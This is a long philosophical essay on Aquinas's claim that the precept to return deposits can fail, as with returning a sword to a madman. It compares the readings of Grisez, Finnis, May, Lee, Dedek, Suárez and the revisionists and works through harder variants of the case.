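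The word "particular" can mean "individual", as this sword is an individual thing, or "specific", as a rule about swords is more specific than a rule about weapons. Aquinas's examples, the rules that require a certain guarantee or manner of return, are specific but still general, since any number of keepers could follow them. The deposit case supports Grisez on this point, because Aquinas explains what is wrong with returning the goods in a few general words that would apply equally to another depositor attacking another country.

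The disagreement affects which other precepts might fail. If precepts fail because human actions involve changeable matter, it seems that any precept about actions could fail, since they all concern the same kind of matter. Grisez notes that some theologians were citing article 4 to show that people must decide in each case whether to follow an accepted norm. But if precepts fail because they leave out something relevant about the choice, a precept that leaves out nothing relevant will not fail.

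### Saving the text or correcting it

May responds to the same theologians but does not think that Aquinas needs correcting. He reads article 4 together with Aquinas's claim that not even God can dispense from the Ten Commandments. As he understands Aquinas, some specific precepts, such as those about promises and borrowed goods, have exceptions, and others, such as the commandments against theft and adultery, have none. He adds that fairness can require a keeper to withhold goods but never justifies stealing them. He cites Patrick Lee, among others, to support the view that Aquinas believed in moral absolutes.

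May and Grisez would give the keeper the same advice, and they largely agree about which precepts are absolute. May has the better case about what Aquinas believed, because Aquinas plainly says in several passages that some precepts never fail. But May does not explain why the argument in article 4 should apply only to deposits. Aquinas also describes the Ten Commandments as conclusions from the first principles, and they too concern human actions, which can turn out one way or another. If that is enough to make one conclusion fail, Aquinas needs a further reason why it does not affect the others. Grisez objects that article 4 does not give such a reason.

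Both men were addressing an active dispute in the Catholic Church. According to Catholic Bridge's *About John Finnis*, Finnis and May became the first two lay members of the Church's International Theological Commission in 1986. Finnis was one of the main drafters of the commission's unpublished project on moral absolutes. *Veritatis Splendor*, the 1993 letter in which Pope John Paul II defended such absolutes, reflects the project's conclusions.

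### Whether contingency is only physical

A Thomist can reply that Grisez has misunderstood what Aquinas meant by contingent things. The impediments in article 4 are circumstances, such as a war, that determine whether returning the deposit would do any good, not details like scratches on a sword or the colour of a dog. What is good to do can vary from case to case, and that is enough to support Aquinas's claim that the precept holds only for the most part.

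Grisez can accept that a war makes a difference. He would say that the keeper can understand this difference and bring it under a principle, so the contingent facts determine which norm applies without making any complete norm false. This is a fair answer, but it weakens the charge of fallacy, because Aquinas never says that the keeper could not understand what had changed.

Grisez's argument rules out only exceptions that no general description could capture. Even if every exception has a general description, there may be too many possible exceptions for anyone to list. Aquinas says in question 120 that human acts vary endlessly. A keeper could understand each variation when he met it, even if he could not have predicted it. The "complete" ethics that would cover the man and his dog may be as unattainable as Suárez's full precept.

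Grisez's first premise also concerns responsibility, whereas article 4 concerns what it is right to do. Suppose a keeper returns some money and has no way of knowing that the owner will spend it on an attack. The keeper is not to blame, but the return is still harmful, and it seems natural to say that the precept is wrong in this case. Grisez could reply that norms guide choices, and that nobody can choose on the basis of facts he does not have. Then he and Aquinas would mean different things by "failure", because Aquinas separates failure in correctness from failure in knowledge.

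### Prudence and nature

Readers who put prudence first also object that if moral principles can fully cover what the keeper understands, his judgment seems to have nothing left to do. Finnis answers that judgment is most necessary for precepts like this one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he says that circumstances affect all affirmative duties and that most of these duties come from the Golden Rule. For both reasons, a person can tell what he should do only if he understands the circumstances and has sound wishes. That takes virtue, so a greedy keeper will apply the Golden Rule badly even if he knows it well.

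Finnis argues that principles are more basic than virtues, because virtues are responses to reasons and people can state reasons as principles. He therefore rejects the view that rules are only rough copies of what a virtuous person would decide. Aquinas arranged much of the *Summa* by virtues, but Finnis thinks this hides how Aquinas argues. To show that something is wrong, Aquinas starts from principles and standards, then restates the result as a matter of virtue. Finnis is close to Koons here, since both think a prudent keeper must have a reason that would count for other keepers. They differ more over whether the keeper may compare the goods at stake.

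Other Thomists object that the school neglects human nature. McInerny, in *The Principles of Natural Law*, criticised Grisez and Finnis for separating facts strictly from values and for treating the first principles of practical reason as not yet moral. Finnis and Grisez (1981), in *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, replied that he had misunderstood their theory. They also complained that he confused whether the theory was true with whether Aquinas had meant it. Finnis was later more conciliatory about nature, and agreed that the basic goods depend on what human beings are like. But he thinks that people learn about human nature by first understanding which goods are worth pursuing, rather than working out the goods from a prior theory of that nature.

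The dispute makes little difference to the deposit. González argued from the purpose of property that the keeper should not give a madman his sword, and the school reaches the same conclusion from fairness. Almost everyone agrees that returning the sword would be bad, whatever theory they hold. The dispute matters more for the precepts that the school calls absolute. The school's case that adultery is wrong in every possible situation depends on two claims, that marriage is a basic good and that nobody may choose against a basic good. Someone who rejects either claim can agree with everything May says about fairness and still think the precept against adultery has exceptions.

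## The fourth view: every concrete norm can fail as this one does

Finnis and May let many precepts fail as the deposit precept does, provided that a few prohibitions never fail. From the late 1960s some Catholic theologians, whom both sides call revisionists, argued that nothing entitles those few to special treatment. On their view, any norm that describes an act in concrete, non-moral words may meet a case in which following it would be wrong. The argument from article 4 is short:

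1. The common principles hold without exception, but the conclusions people draw from them hold only for the most part.
2. The norms against killing, taking other people's property and sleeping with other people's spouses are conclusions too. Aquinas himself derives "one should not kill" from "one should not do evil to anyone".
3. So these norms also hold only for the most part.
4. "Do not kill unjustly" has no exceptions, but only because its wording already contains the verdict.

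The American theologian John Dedek summarises the thinking behind this in *Intrinsically Evil Acts* (1979). Revisionists say that acts such as killing are bad in a "premoral", "physical" or "ontic" sense, because somebody loses a life or some other good. They hold that nobody can call such an act morally wrong before considering its circumstances and its end. Keeping a sword from its owner always does him some premoral harm, but his madness is reason enough to do it. Revisionists reason about killing in the same way, though the harm is much worse and a sufficient reason is much rarer.

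In practice the argument was mostly about sex and medicine. Dedek lists contraception, sterilisation, abortion, masturbation and homosexual activity as the subjects on which theologians were disputing the Church's absolute prohibitions. Rhonheimer (1994), in *"Intrinsically Evil Acts" and the Moral Viewpoint*, says that these theologians consider all of a person's further goals, and then weigh all the foreseen consequences, before they say what the person has done and whether it was right.

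Some theologians who reasoned from consequences did not go so far as to claim that every concrete norm can fail. Hörmann (1978), in *Are there absolutely binding moral norms*, reports one who thought that the prohibitions on torture and on violence done to a woman might hold without exception, because those acts are disordered in every circumstance anyone can think of. Such a norm is absolute because people have looked for an exception and failed to find one, whereas an exception to the deposit precept is easy to find.

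The revisionists' position has one clear advantage, which is that it doesn't require a test for telling the precepts that fail from those that never do. Suárez and Grisez both needed such a test, and neither found one that was easy to apply.

Aquinas also makes a remark that helps the revisionists against May, who had contrasted deposits with theft. In question 100, on the moral precepts of the Old Law, Aquinas explains how to count the Ten Commandments. He says that when a negative precept includes an affirmative one, the two count as one. For example, there is no separate commandment to give property back to its owner, because "Thou shalt not steal" already includes it. The deposit precept therefore seems to be part of a commandment, and if that part can fail, one may ask why the rest cannot. May could answer that the commandment requires a return only where keeping the goods would be stealing,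 and that a keeper who locks up a traitor's money is not stealing it. This is a good answer, but it depends on what counts as stealing, which is the question the revisionists want to discuss.

### Which texts the revisionists use

The best-known revisionist studies of Aquinas rely on passages other than article 4, although it looks like the obvious text for this view. John Milhaven, in "Moral Absolutes in Thomas Aquinas" (1968), and Dedek both argue from what Aquinas says about dispensations, which are a lawgiver's permissions to act against a law in a particular case. Dedek notes in a footnote that Aquinas's terms "primary" and "secondary" precepts have a different sense in article 4 than in his early work. The American theologian Charles Curran did cite article 4 for this view, in a 1968 essay that May singles out for criticism.

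The German theologian Franz Scholz also used the dispensation texts. In *Durch ethische Grenzsituationen aufgeworfene Normenprobleme* (1975; roughly, "problems about norms raised by ethical borderline situations"), he looked for solutions in Aquinas and his contemporary Bonaventure. According to Dedek, Scholz concluded that Aquinas never rejected the idea of intrinsically evil acts but supplied a basis for rejecting it by separating factual notions, such as killing, from value notions, such as murder.

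Louis Janssens, a Belgian theologian, took a third route in "Ontic Evil and Moral Evil". He started from Aquinas's general account of human action, in which the end a person intends gives the act its form and the outward behaviour is its matter. Locking a sword in a chest is then only the matter of an act, and whether it is theft or protection depends on what the keeper is trying to do. Many of Janssens's opponents would agree about the sword, but they disagree with him about acts such as adultery, where they think what the person chooses is already bad, whatever its purpose.

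### Aquinas's two answers about dispensation

The dispensation texts deal with God's commands to Abraham, Hosea and the Israelites, which Aquinas also discusses in article 5. These commands seem to require murder, adultery and theft, so medieval theologians asked whether God can dispense people from the Ten Commandments.

Aquinas gave two answers. One depends on the traditional division of the Ten Commandments into a first table of three, which concern God, and a second table of seven, which concern other people. In the first book of his early commentary on the *Sentences* (the standard theology textbook of the time), and again in *On Evil*, he says that God can dispense people from the second table but not from the first. Patrick Lee explains the reasoning in *Permanence of the Ten Commandments* (1981). A person's goodness depends ultimately on being rightly ordered to God. God can preserve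 that order by a kind of miracle even when he sets aside the usual order between one person and another, but he cannot dispense anyone from being ordered to him.

The other answer is that God cannot dispense anyone from any of the ten. Aquinas gives it in the third book of the same commentary and in question 100, article 8 of the *Summa*. The argument in the *Summa* runs as follows:

1. A dispensation is in order when following the letter of a law would defeat what the lawgiver intended.
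2. Lawgivers intend the common good first, and then the order of justice and virtue that preserves it.
3. A precept that simply states this intention can never defeat it, so it allows no dispensation.
4. The first table states the order of human beings to God, who is their final common good. The second states the order of justice, that nobody should suffer anything undue and that everyone should receive what is due.
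5. So none of the ten allows a dispensation.

Aquinas illustrates the third step with two possible city laws. One forbids anyone to betray the state to its enemies, and nobody could be dispensed from it. The other requires some men from each ward to keep watch during a siege, and the authorities may excuse a few who are more useful elsewhere. The deposit precept resembles the law about the watch. It usually serves justice and the safety of the community, but a keeper who followed it when an invader asked for his money back would be doing much the same as betraying the city.

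### Aquinas's reply to the argument from failure

The first objection in article 8 closely resembles the revisionists' argument from article 4. The objector says that the commandments belong to natural law, that natural law fails in some cases, as Aristotle taught, and that this failure is a reason for dispensation. Aquinas rejects the conclusion, saying that Aristotle was speaking about certain fixed ways of observing justice, which do fail in some cases, and not about natural law insofar as it contains the order of justice itself.

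So Aquinas knew that someone could argue from the failure of particular precepts that the commandments can fail too, and he thought the inference was mistaken. May's reading of him depends on this. But Aquinas's example of a principle that never fails is that "justice should be preserved", which a revisionist would accept. The dispute is over whether any concretely described act, such as "killing an innocent person", is always unjust.

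In reply to another objection, Aquinas explains how each biblical command fits with the commandments:

| Command | Commandment it seems to break | Why Aquinas says it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham is to kill Isaac | against killing | God imposes death on everyone for original sin, and Abraham would carry out that sentence |
| Hosea is to take an unfaithful woman | against adultery | she was his by the command of God, who instituted marriage |
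| The Israelites are to take the Egyptians' goods | against stealing | the goods were due to them by God's decision |

He concludes more generally that the commandments are unchangeable in the justice they contain, but that whether a particular act counts as murder, theft or adultery can change. Only God can change this in matters such as marriage, while human authorities can change it in matters under their control. If a court orders someone to surrender a field, for instance, taking it away is not theft.

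Revisionists take this passage to support their view. If the commandment against killing forbids only "undue" killing, and an authority decides what is due, then the commandment has no exceptions for the same reason that Suárez's full precept about deposits has none.

### Milhaven and Dedek

Lee reports that Milhaven accepts more of the traditional reading than this might suggest, agreeing that Aquinas prohibits certain acts, identifiable by their physical effects, as means to any end. Milhaven then asks how God could authorise them, and answers that God may dispose of human life, property and procreation as he likes, provided that he still directs people to himself. Human beings may not do the same because God has given them only limited authority. He has given the state enough to execute criminals, but has given private persons less.

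On this account, the prohibition on killing the innocent depends on how much authority God freely decides to share. Milhaven suggests that God may have shared more than Aquinas knew, since modern people have much more power over nature and life than medieval people did. If Aquinas had understood this, his own principles might have led him to reconsider the absolutes. Lee replies that even if morality did depend on God sharing his authority, people would need a clear message from him that he had done so. An increase in human power is not obviously such a message, since a keeper can gain more power over a deposited sword without gaining any more right to it.

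Dedek examines a series of theologians, most of whom taught at Paris in the century before Aquinas, and finds that nearly all of them call certain acts evil in themselves (*secundum se*) and say that no purpose can justify them. But when they discuss Abraham and Hosea, they explain that the names of these acts already imply a sinful will. Peter of Poitiers reads the commandments as saying "Thou shalt not unjustly" do this or that. Philip the Chancellor says that God could command a man to sleep with a prostitute but not to fornicate, since fornication means doing it out of lust. Albert the Great says that God allowed Abraham to kill an innocent person for a good purpose but could not have allowed him to do it from anger or revenge.

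Dedek thinks Aquinas used the phrase in the same way. In one of his public disputations, Aquinas says that homicide is never permissible, but explains that by "homicide" he means only the undue killing of a man. Dedek therefore sees no conflict between the two answers about dispensation, since in his view God can permit the physical acts that the second table mentions but not injustice. Dedek's sequel, *Intrinsically Evil Acts* (1983), follows the question through the fifty years after Aquinas's death and credits the doctrine of intrinsically evil acts to Durand of St Pourçain, a fourteenth-century opponent of Aquinas's school.

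Lying does not fit this pattern, as Dedek admits. Aquinas says that words are by nature signs of thought, so anyone who says what is not in his mind misuses them, and that this is wrong even when it would prevent harm. "Saying what one does not think" describes an act without judging it and is as concrete as "keeping another man's sword", yet Aquinas allows no exception. Peter of Poitiers had shown how to make one by arguing that Jacob spoke falsely but did not lie when he claimed to be his brother Esau. Dedek thinks that Aquinas should have done the same to be consistent, but that he deferred to Augustine, who had condemned every lie. Bonaventure, who also followed Augustine, conceded that it was difficult to give a reason for this.

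Dedek set out to discover what Aquinas thought, and on this subject Aquinas thought that a concrete norm had no exceptions. Dedek can say at most that Aquinas never claimed God could not dispense from it. Dedek may still be right about what consistency required.

### Lee's reply: the act changed, not the precept

In his commentary on the *Sentences*, Aquinas says in book 1 that God can dispense from the second table, denies it in book 3 and affirms it again in book 4. Lee first argues that Aquinas is unlikely to have changed his mind twice in one work, so the answers probably conflict only in words. Dedek agrees, but thinks the ambiguity lies in what the commandments forbid, while Lee thinks it lies in the word "dispensation". Lee objects that on Dedek's reading Aquinas would still be changing his mind, now about the meaning of God's law. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a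 writer can use "kill" in a broad and a narrow sense without changing his mind, just as he can with "dispensation".

Lee's main argument is better. In book 3, Aquinas distinguishes a precept from the conditions an act must meet to violate it. To steal is to take what belongs to someone else. When God gave the Egyptians' goods to the Israelites, the precept against stealing did not change, but the Israelites were now taking what was theirs. Similarly, a man fornicates only with a woman who is not his wife, and God made the woman Hosea's wife. These conditions are facts about ownership and marriage. If Aquinas had meant only that the acts became permissible when the conditions changed, Lee says, his argument would have been circular, because he uses the changed conditions to explain why the acts became permissible.

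Lee supports this by distinguishing an act of nature, which is the outward behaviour, from a human act, which is what a person chooses. Intercourse between spouses and intercourse between strangers may be the same act of nature, but the people choose different things. Someone who describes only the behaviour will think God made an exception. Lee suggests Aquinas was speaking in this loose way when he said God could dispense.

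He also denies that "unjust killing" just means "immoral killing". For Aquinas, justice is a certain equality in what people have and owe, and one can often establish who owes what before asking what anyone should do. The deposit case partly supports this, since anyone can know that the sword belongs to the madman without having decided whether to return it. But his ownership does not settle whether he should have it today.

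Abraham's case is much harder for Lee than the other two. Goods can change owners and people can marry, but Isaac did not become guilty of anything. Aquinas says that everyone is under sentence of death for original sin. Lee adds that someone who carries out a superior's decision has no project of his own, so Abraham intended only what God intended. On Lee's reading, God intends the order of justice, and the death is a side effect. It is hard to believe that a man holding a knife over his son does not intend his son's death. If Abraham did not, an executioner could also claim not to intend the death of any prisoner he kills. Lee notes that Aquinas never explicitly applies this reasoning to a human judge.

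John Duns Scotus, who taught a generation after Aquinas, thought it simpler to admit the exception. May quotes Scotus's definition of a true dispensation, which lifts the prohibition on an act while all the act's circumstances stay the same. Scotus thought God had given Abraham such a dispensation. He did not think the case of the Egyptians' goods was one, because God had transferred ownership of the goods. Even a theologian who believed in real dispensations could therefore accept Lee's explanation of that case.

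However one interprets Abraham's case, it lends little support to exceptions made by human authority. Scotus and Aquinas agree that only God could have authorised the killing. Lee explains that, for Aquinas, a ruler is responsible only for the community's welfare in this life and so may not punish anyone for original sin. Aquinas also holds that killing a man who keeps his human dignity is wrong in itself, and that not even the state may kill the innocent. He thinks people lose this dignity by committing grave crimes. Many readers now reject that view of criminals, but rejecting it leaves his prohibition on killing the innocent in place.

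Unlike Abraham, the keeper of a deposit needs no permission from God or anyone else to refuse to return an invader's money. Aquinas expects him to see for himself that returning it would be unreasonable. In the fourth book of the commentary, by contrast, Aquinas says that the precept against having several wives holds only generally, but that only God, as its author, can grant a dispensation from it, because it is so hard to judge when it does not apply. A revisionist who uses both sets of texts combines the range of exceptions in the stories about God with the keeper's right to decide when an exception applies, which Aquinas never does.

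On Lee's own account of article 4, the unchangeable precepts require people to pursue basic goods, such as life and society, and never to act directly against them. The precepts that fail in a few cases describe institutions and practices that usually promote those goods. Returning deposits is such a practice, so people may suspend it when it works against the goods it is supposed to serve.

### The tyrant's wife

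May also argues against the revisionists by citing Aquinas's refusal to excuse a man who commits adultery with a tyrant's wife to bring the tyrant down.

The adultery case is unusually close to the deposit case because the country is in danger in both. Aquinas accepts an invader's threat to the country as grounds for an exception to the precept about deposits, but he does not accept a tyrant's ongoing oppression of the country as grounds for an exception to the precept about adultery. If he had thought that every concrete norm gives way when following it would do serious public harm, he should have allowed both exceptions or explained what was different about the tyrant.

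Revisionists can answer that "adultery" is a moral word, so Aquinas is saying only that wrongful intercourse is always wrong. But then he could have given the easier reply that sleeping with a tyrant's wife to free one's country is not adultery, just as he said that Hosea's act was not. He does not say this. The woman was still another man's wife, and the plan to save the country did not change that. Aquinas apparently thinks that God can change the facts that make an act adultery but that a good result cannot.

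This is strong evidence that Aquinas believed in moral absolutes, but much weaker evidence that adultery is always wrong. A revisionist may grant the first point and still say that Aquinas was mistaken, because article 4 gives no reason for exempting absolutes from failure. Grisez, who defended the absolutes, made a similar complaint about the article. But the revisionist can no longer claim Aquinas's authority for the view that every concrete norm can fail.

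### Whether the bandits help

Article 4's second example, the Germans who saw nothing wrong in banditry, seems to favour Lee and May. Aquinas shows how a conclusion can fail in correctness with a precept to do something, namely to return deposits. He uses a prohibition, the one against robbery, for a conclusion that fails only in people's knowledge, since banditry was wrong for the Germans whatever they believed. Anyone who reads article 4 as saying that all concrete norms fail in correctness would have to explain why Aquinas doesn't say so about robbery.

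The example shows only that the prohibition was right in the Germans' case, where the raiders had no good excuse. It does not prove that the prohibition never fails. The precept about deposits is also right in most cases, and a tribe of dishonest keepers might fail to recognise it. Aquinas says that particular conclusions can fail to be right and can fail to be recognised, and he does not say that each conclusion can fail in only one of these ways.

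"Banditry" has the same difficulty as "theft". Suppose that a starving village raids a merchant's grain store. Aquinas, like Suárez, would probably deny that the villagers were robbers, because of their extreme need. A revisionist would say that the norm against taking other people's goods by force had failed. The two would agree about the villagers, and the example of the bandits would not settle which description was better.

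### Article 4 in church documents

Pope John Paul II rejected the revisionist view in *Veritatis Splendor*. Later Vatican documents have nevertheless made use of article 4.

In 2009 the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican on doctrine, published *In Search of a Universal Ethic*, a text on natural law. It draws on article 4 to explain why moral conclusions become more variable and less certain as they come closer to concrete situations. Its examples are changes over time in moral thinking about slavery, lending at interest, duelling and the death penalty. The commission adds that deduction by syllogism is not adequate in morals and that moralists also need experience. It calls natural law a source of inspiration for personal decisions, not a finished set of rules imposed on people in advance. This is close to the first view, on which the keeper needs prudence as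 well as precepts. However, the examples are of different kinds. The earlier acceptance of slavery is most naturally explained as a failure in knowledge, since slavery was already wrong before people recognised it, while the change over interest may owe more to changes in how money is used.

Pope Francis gave the article much more prominence in *Amoris Laetitia* (2016), his document on the family. Its eighth chapter discusses divorced Catholics who have remarried in a civil ceremony but whom the Church regards as still married to their first spouses. In paragraph 304 Francis says that it is not enough to ask whether a person's actions fit a general rule. He asks readers to remember Aquinas's teaching and quotes the lines of article 4 about principles failing more often as people descend into detail. He says that general rules set out a good that nobody may ever disregard, but that their wording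 cannot provide for every situation. He adds that a judgment about a particular situation cannot become a rule.

His quotation leaves out the deposit and the invader, so a reader can't tell that Aquinas was illustrating how a precept about returning something can fail. It does include Aquinas's remark that people do not all know a correct conclusion equally well, so it covers failures in knowledge as well as in correctness.

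The omission matters because critics asked which kind of failure Francis had in mind. Later in 2016, four cardinals sent him formal questions, including whether Catholics should still accept, after paragraph 304, the teaching of *Veritatis Splendor* that there are absolute norms against intrinsically evil acts. The same year, Finnis and Grisez published an open letter asking Francis to condemn several positions that they thought people were misusing the document to support. One was that every general moral rule has exceptions, even a divine commandment against a specific kind of act.

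Defenders such as the Italian philosopher Rocco Buttiglione replied that the chapter is about how responsible people are for what they do. On this reading, the norm against adultery has no exceptions, but someone who breaks it under pressure, or without fully understanding it, may be much less to blame. The paragraphs just before 304 support this reading, since they discuss circumstances that reduce responsibility. Francis told a group of Jesuits in 2017 that the morality of *Amoris Laetitia* was that of Aquinas.

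If Buttiglione is right, the deposit example did not suit Francis's purpose, and he lost little by omitting it. The keeper who refuses to return a deposit to an invader needs no excuse, because he has done the right thing. Aquinas's discussion in article 6 of how passion stops people from applying principles they know would have been more relevant. But Francis also says that the wording of general rules cannot cover every situation, which is a point about rules, not blame. It resembles Suárez's claim that people state precepts too briefly. Suárez still thought that a few precepts, such as the one against lying, needed no further conditions, and paragraph 304 does not say whether the precept against adultery is one of these.

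## Where the views part: harder versions of the deposit case

González, Suárez, Finnis and the revisionists would all say that a keeper should not return a madman's sword to him, so we cannot use that case to decide which of them is right. By changing one feature at a time, we can find cases where their reasons lead to different answers, though they discussed few of these cases themselves. In the table, "stated" means someone who holds the view gave the verdict or a test that yields it. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from what they wrote about other things. "Keep" always means holding the goods for now, not taking them for oneself.

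| Change to the case | Aquinas himself | Prudence | Full precept | New natural law | Revisionists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keeper only suspects misuse | no verdict on deposits | return (stated) | unclear | keep briefly (inferred) | depends on the odds (inferred) |
| The depositor would harm only himself | keep (stated) | keep (inferred) | keep (stated for suicide) | keep (stated for stolen goods) | keep (inferred) |
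| The goods are money for arms | keep (stated) | keep (inferred) | keep (inferred) | keep (inferred) | keep (inferred) |
| The depositor's country is in the wrong | no verdict on deposits | return (inferred) | return (inferred) | return (inferred) | return if the revolt can succeed (inferred) |
| Someone else will supply the weapon | no verdict on deposits | keep (inferred) | keep (inferred) | unclear | return (inferred) |
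| The depositor is sane again | return (stated) | return (stated) | return (stated) | return (inferred) | return (inferred) |

### Suspicion

Suppose the owner seems calm, but a neighbour reports hearing him threaten his brother-in-law. González requires well-grounded reasons for refusing, and one neighbour's report hardly provides them, so on her account the keeper should return the sword.

Suárez's precept binds the keeper to return the goods when he can do so without harm to another. Whether he can depends on what the owner will do, which the keeper doesn't know. Suárez would need a further rule about how to act in doubt.

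In *What Are People's Responsibilities with Regard to Restitution?*, Grisez says that people should ask how settling a doubt either way would change a fair judgment. This favours a short delay, because returning the sword tonight may lead to a death if the neighbour is right, while waiting until morning does the owner very little harm if the neighbour is wrong. A revisionist would also wait until morning, but might go on refusing for months if the threatened harm were bad enough, even if it were unlikely.

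### Harm to the depositor alone

The verdicts of Aquinas, Garcia and Grisez all cover a man who wants his sword back to kill himself. The case of a man who wants his money back to drink himself to death is harder. Suárez's phrase "harm to another" may include harm to the depositor, or it may mean only harm to third parties. If it means only harm to third parties, the drinker's harm to himself doesn't count, and the keeper's only reason to withhold the money is charity, which Suárez also mentions.

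The new natural lawyers can't appeal to the townspeople here. They settle the madman's case by what he wanted while sane, but the drinker may have been sane and wanted to drink for twenty years. They would have to discount his wish as corrupt, which gives a keeper a good deal of power over another adult. González's appeal to the purpose of property doesn't settle the case either, since ownership serves both a person's health and his control over his own affairs. A revisionist would have to compare the two, and revisionists might easily disagree about which matters more.

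### Money instead of weapons

Cicero and Aquinas both say that the keeper should refuse to return the enemy's money, so the verdict is the same for money as for a sword. But what the keeper has to show is different, because an invader has one obvious use for a sword and could spend money on food as well as weapons.

Suppose the invader says that half the money is for his children. A new natural lawyer could ask what the children may fairly expect, and advise the keeper to send their half to them directly. A revisionist might point out that this frees the same amount of the father's other money for spears, and advise keeping the whole deposit. Prudent keepers and keepers who followed Suárez could choose either course, depending on whether they thought first of harm or of charity.

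### A country in the wrong

In Article 4, Aquinas assumes that fighting against one's country is harmful. But the depositor may be the subject of a tyrant and want his sword back so he can join an uprising. Aquinas says in question 42 of the second half of the second part that overthrowing a tyrant is not sedition, unless the disorder harms the people more than the tyranny did. So he would probably let the keeper return the sword.

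All four views can reach this verdict, but Suárez can't reach it through his condition about harm, because the sword will certainly harm the tyrant's guards. He needs the broader condition of justice, so the keeper must know which wars are just before he can apply a precept about deposits. The new natural lawyers must show that the guards have no fair complaint and that it is fair to expose the other townspeople to the fighting. Readers who rely on prudence must show that the owner is using his property for the common good. For a revisionist, much depends on whether the rising can succeed, since a hopeless one only gets people killed. Aquinas's qualification about disorder is a similar reason for caution.

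### A smith who will sell him another

If a smith across the road will sell the invader an equally good sword, the keeper's refusal protects nobody. The nearest case in Aquinas comes from *Whether it is lawful to borrow money under a condition of usury?*, where an objector compares leaving money with a usurer to leaving a sword with a madman. Aquinas replies that a depositor shares the usurer's guilt if the usurer could not otherwise lend at interest. But if the usurer has other funds and the depositor only wants his money kept safe, the depositor does not sin.

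This suggests that a keeper may return a sword to someone who could arm himself anyway, if the keeper wants only to pay what he owes. But the invader has asked for this sword for this attack, whereas the usurer's customer isn't answering a request for help with a particular loan. Aquinas also treats helpers differently in article 7 of *Restitution*, on who must compensate the victim of a robbery. An adviser owes compensation only if his advice very probably led to the robbery. Someone who takes part and shares in the spoils always owes it, and Aquinas doesn't ask whether the robbers could have managed without him. A keeper who hands over a weapon does more than advise but less than take part, so neither rule clearly covers him.

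The views divide most sharply here. González holds that the keeper is still arming an attacker, whatever the smith does. García-Huidobro, explaining Suárez, says that nobody may collaborate directly in another person's wrong, which also rules out the return. But a revisionist who weighs consequences has little reason left to refuse to return the deposit.

Grisez distinguishes formal cooperation, in which a helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose, from material cooperation, in which he helps without sharing it. A keeper who returns the sword only because he owes it cooperates materially, and Grisez would ask whether he may fairly accept the deaths as a side effect. The case for refusing is weaker because the owner could buy another sword from the smith. Yet the keeper would probably resent a neighbour who armed someone to attack him, even if the attacker could have bought a weapon from the smith,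 and on Grisez's view that resentment is some evidence of unfairness.

### The owner recovers

On every view, the keeper should return the sword once the owner is sane. If the owner dies mad, Aquinas's general rule in *Restitution* is that the keeper owes it to the heir, whom Aquinas counts as the same person as the owner for this purpose. So the debt remains even after the keeper can no longer return the sword to the owner.

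In a harder version of the case, the owner goes mad every spring and asks for his sword back in autumn, when he is sane. The revisionist and the prudent keeper can weigh how likely he is to give it up again before spring. Suárez must say whether a harm six months away counts as a harm in returning it. A new natural lawyer could simply ask the owner, who knows more than anyone about what happens to him in spring.

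### Outweighed, inapplicable or only late

The keeper's refusal to return the sword can be described in different ways. A stronger duty may outweigh his duty to return it, he may have no duty to return it in this case, or he may be carrying out the duty late.

The idea that he is only late relies on the point that an affirmative precept need not be acted on at every moment. In article 8 of *Restitution*, an objector uses this point to argue that people may put off returning what they owe. Aquinas rejects the argument because keeping someone's goods against his will stops him from using them and so injures him. The precept to return things therefore includes a prohibition on keeping them. The holder must either return the goods immediately or ask for more time from someone who can grant it. A madman is in no state to grant more time, and an invader will refuse.

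Lateness alone therefore doesn't excuse the keeper. Aquinas does excuse people while they are unable to pay. Grisez says that "possible" here means morally as well as physically possible, so a keeper who could return the sword only by doing wrong might count as unable. But this assumes that returning the sword would be wrong, and the delay was supposed to help explain why.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of outweighed duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that a promise creates a *prima facie* duty, which is what the person ought to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The duty to keep the promise still counts in such a conflict, but it is outweighed. The revisionists' talk of premoral harm to the owner fits this account well. Grisez does not accept the account, because he thinks the norm about promises becomes more specific in such a case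 rather than being outweighed.

Whether the duty to return a deposit is outweighed or simply does not apply may vary from case to case. The duty exists for the owner's benefit, and returning a sword to a madman does him no good, so it does not yet seem to apply. The owner of blankets in a plague house is cold and has done nothing wrong. If he knows the danger and has a safe way to air them, his claim is real, but the keeper may still have to refuse it for the village's sake, so "outweighed" fits his case better. The invader loses something useful to him, but he has no right to use it as he plans, so the duty seems not to apply rather than to be narrowly outweighed by the safety of a town.

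### What the keeper still owes

If one duty merely outweighs another, something of the outweighed duty should remain. Ross thought that people who rightly break a promise in order to relieve someone's distress feel compunction, though not shame, and should make it up to the person they promised. By the same reasoning, the keeper of the blankets should lend their owner some clean ones.

Grisez reaches the same result without Ross's theory. In *What Are People's Responsibilities with Regard to Restitution?*, an electrical firm that would be ruined by meeting a deadline may miss it, but must pay the damages in its contract. A father who has promised to take his children to the zoo may play golf with an important customer instead, but should bring home a treat. Grisez bases both obligations on fairness. The children lost their outing for the sake of their father's business, and he would want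 something in return if he were in their place.

The invader is a good test between the two explanations. It would be odd if the keeper owed him an apology or interest because the invader could not buy spears in time. Ross can answer that the invader had a claim only to the money, which he will get back after the war. But he will get it back late, and Ross's account seems to require some amends for the delay. Fairness does not, because the invader could hardly ask the town to compensate him for a failed attack on it. Suárez also avoids the apology, since in his view the full precept never required the keeper to return the money in this case. But for the same reason, he needs a separate precept to explain why the keeper should lend the other owner blankets. The new natural lawyers best explain why one owner is due something extra and the other is not.

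The keeper's debts also depend on whether he was right to refuse. In *Restitution*, Aquinas says that a keeper owes nothing if the deposit is taken from him through no fault of his own, because he was doing the owner a favour. A keeper who guards a madman's sword is still doing him a favour. But if he withheld it from a sane man because of a false rumour, he was not doing the owner a favour, and if a thief then takes the sword, it seems unfair for the owner to bear the whole loss. Similarly, Aquinas says that a debtor who pays late owes some compensation for the profit the creditor might have made with the money, but less than the full profit, because the creditor had only a prospect of it. Grisez adds that people can owe restitution without having sinned, so an honest mistake would not excuse the keeper.

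### Who may judge, and on what evidence

Aquinas gives two kinds of advice to a keeper who has to decide whether his neighbour is dangerous. In *Whether doubts should be interpreted for the best?*, he says that people should think well of others unless there are evident signs of wickedness. He accepts that they will then be deceived more often, but argues that it is better to be wrong often about wicked people than less often about good ones, because only the second mistake injures anyone.

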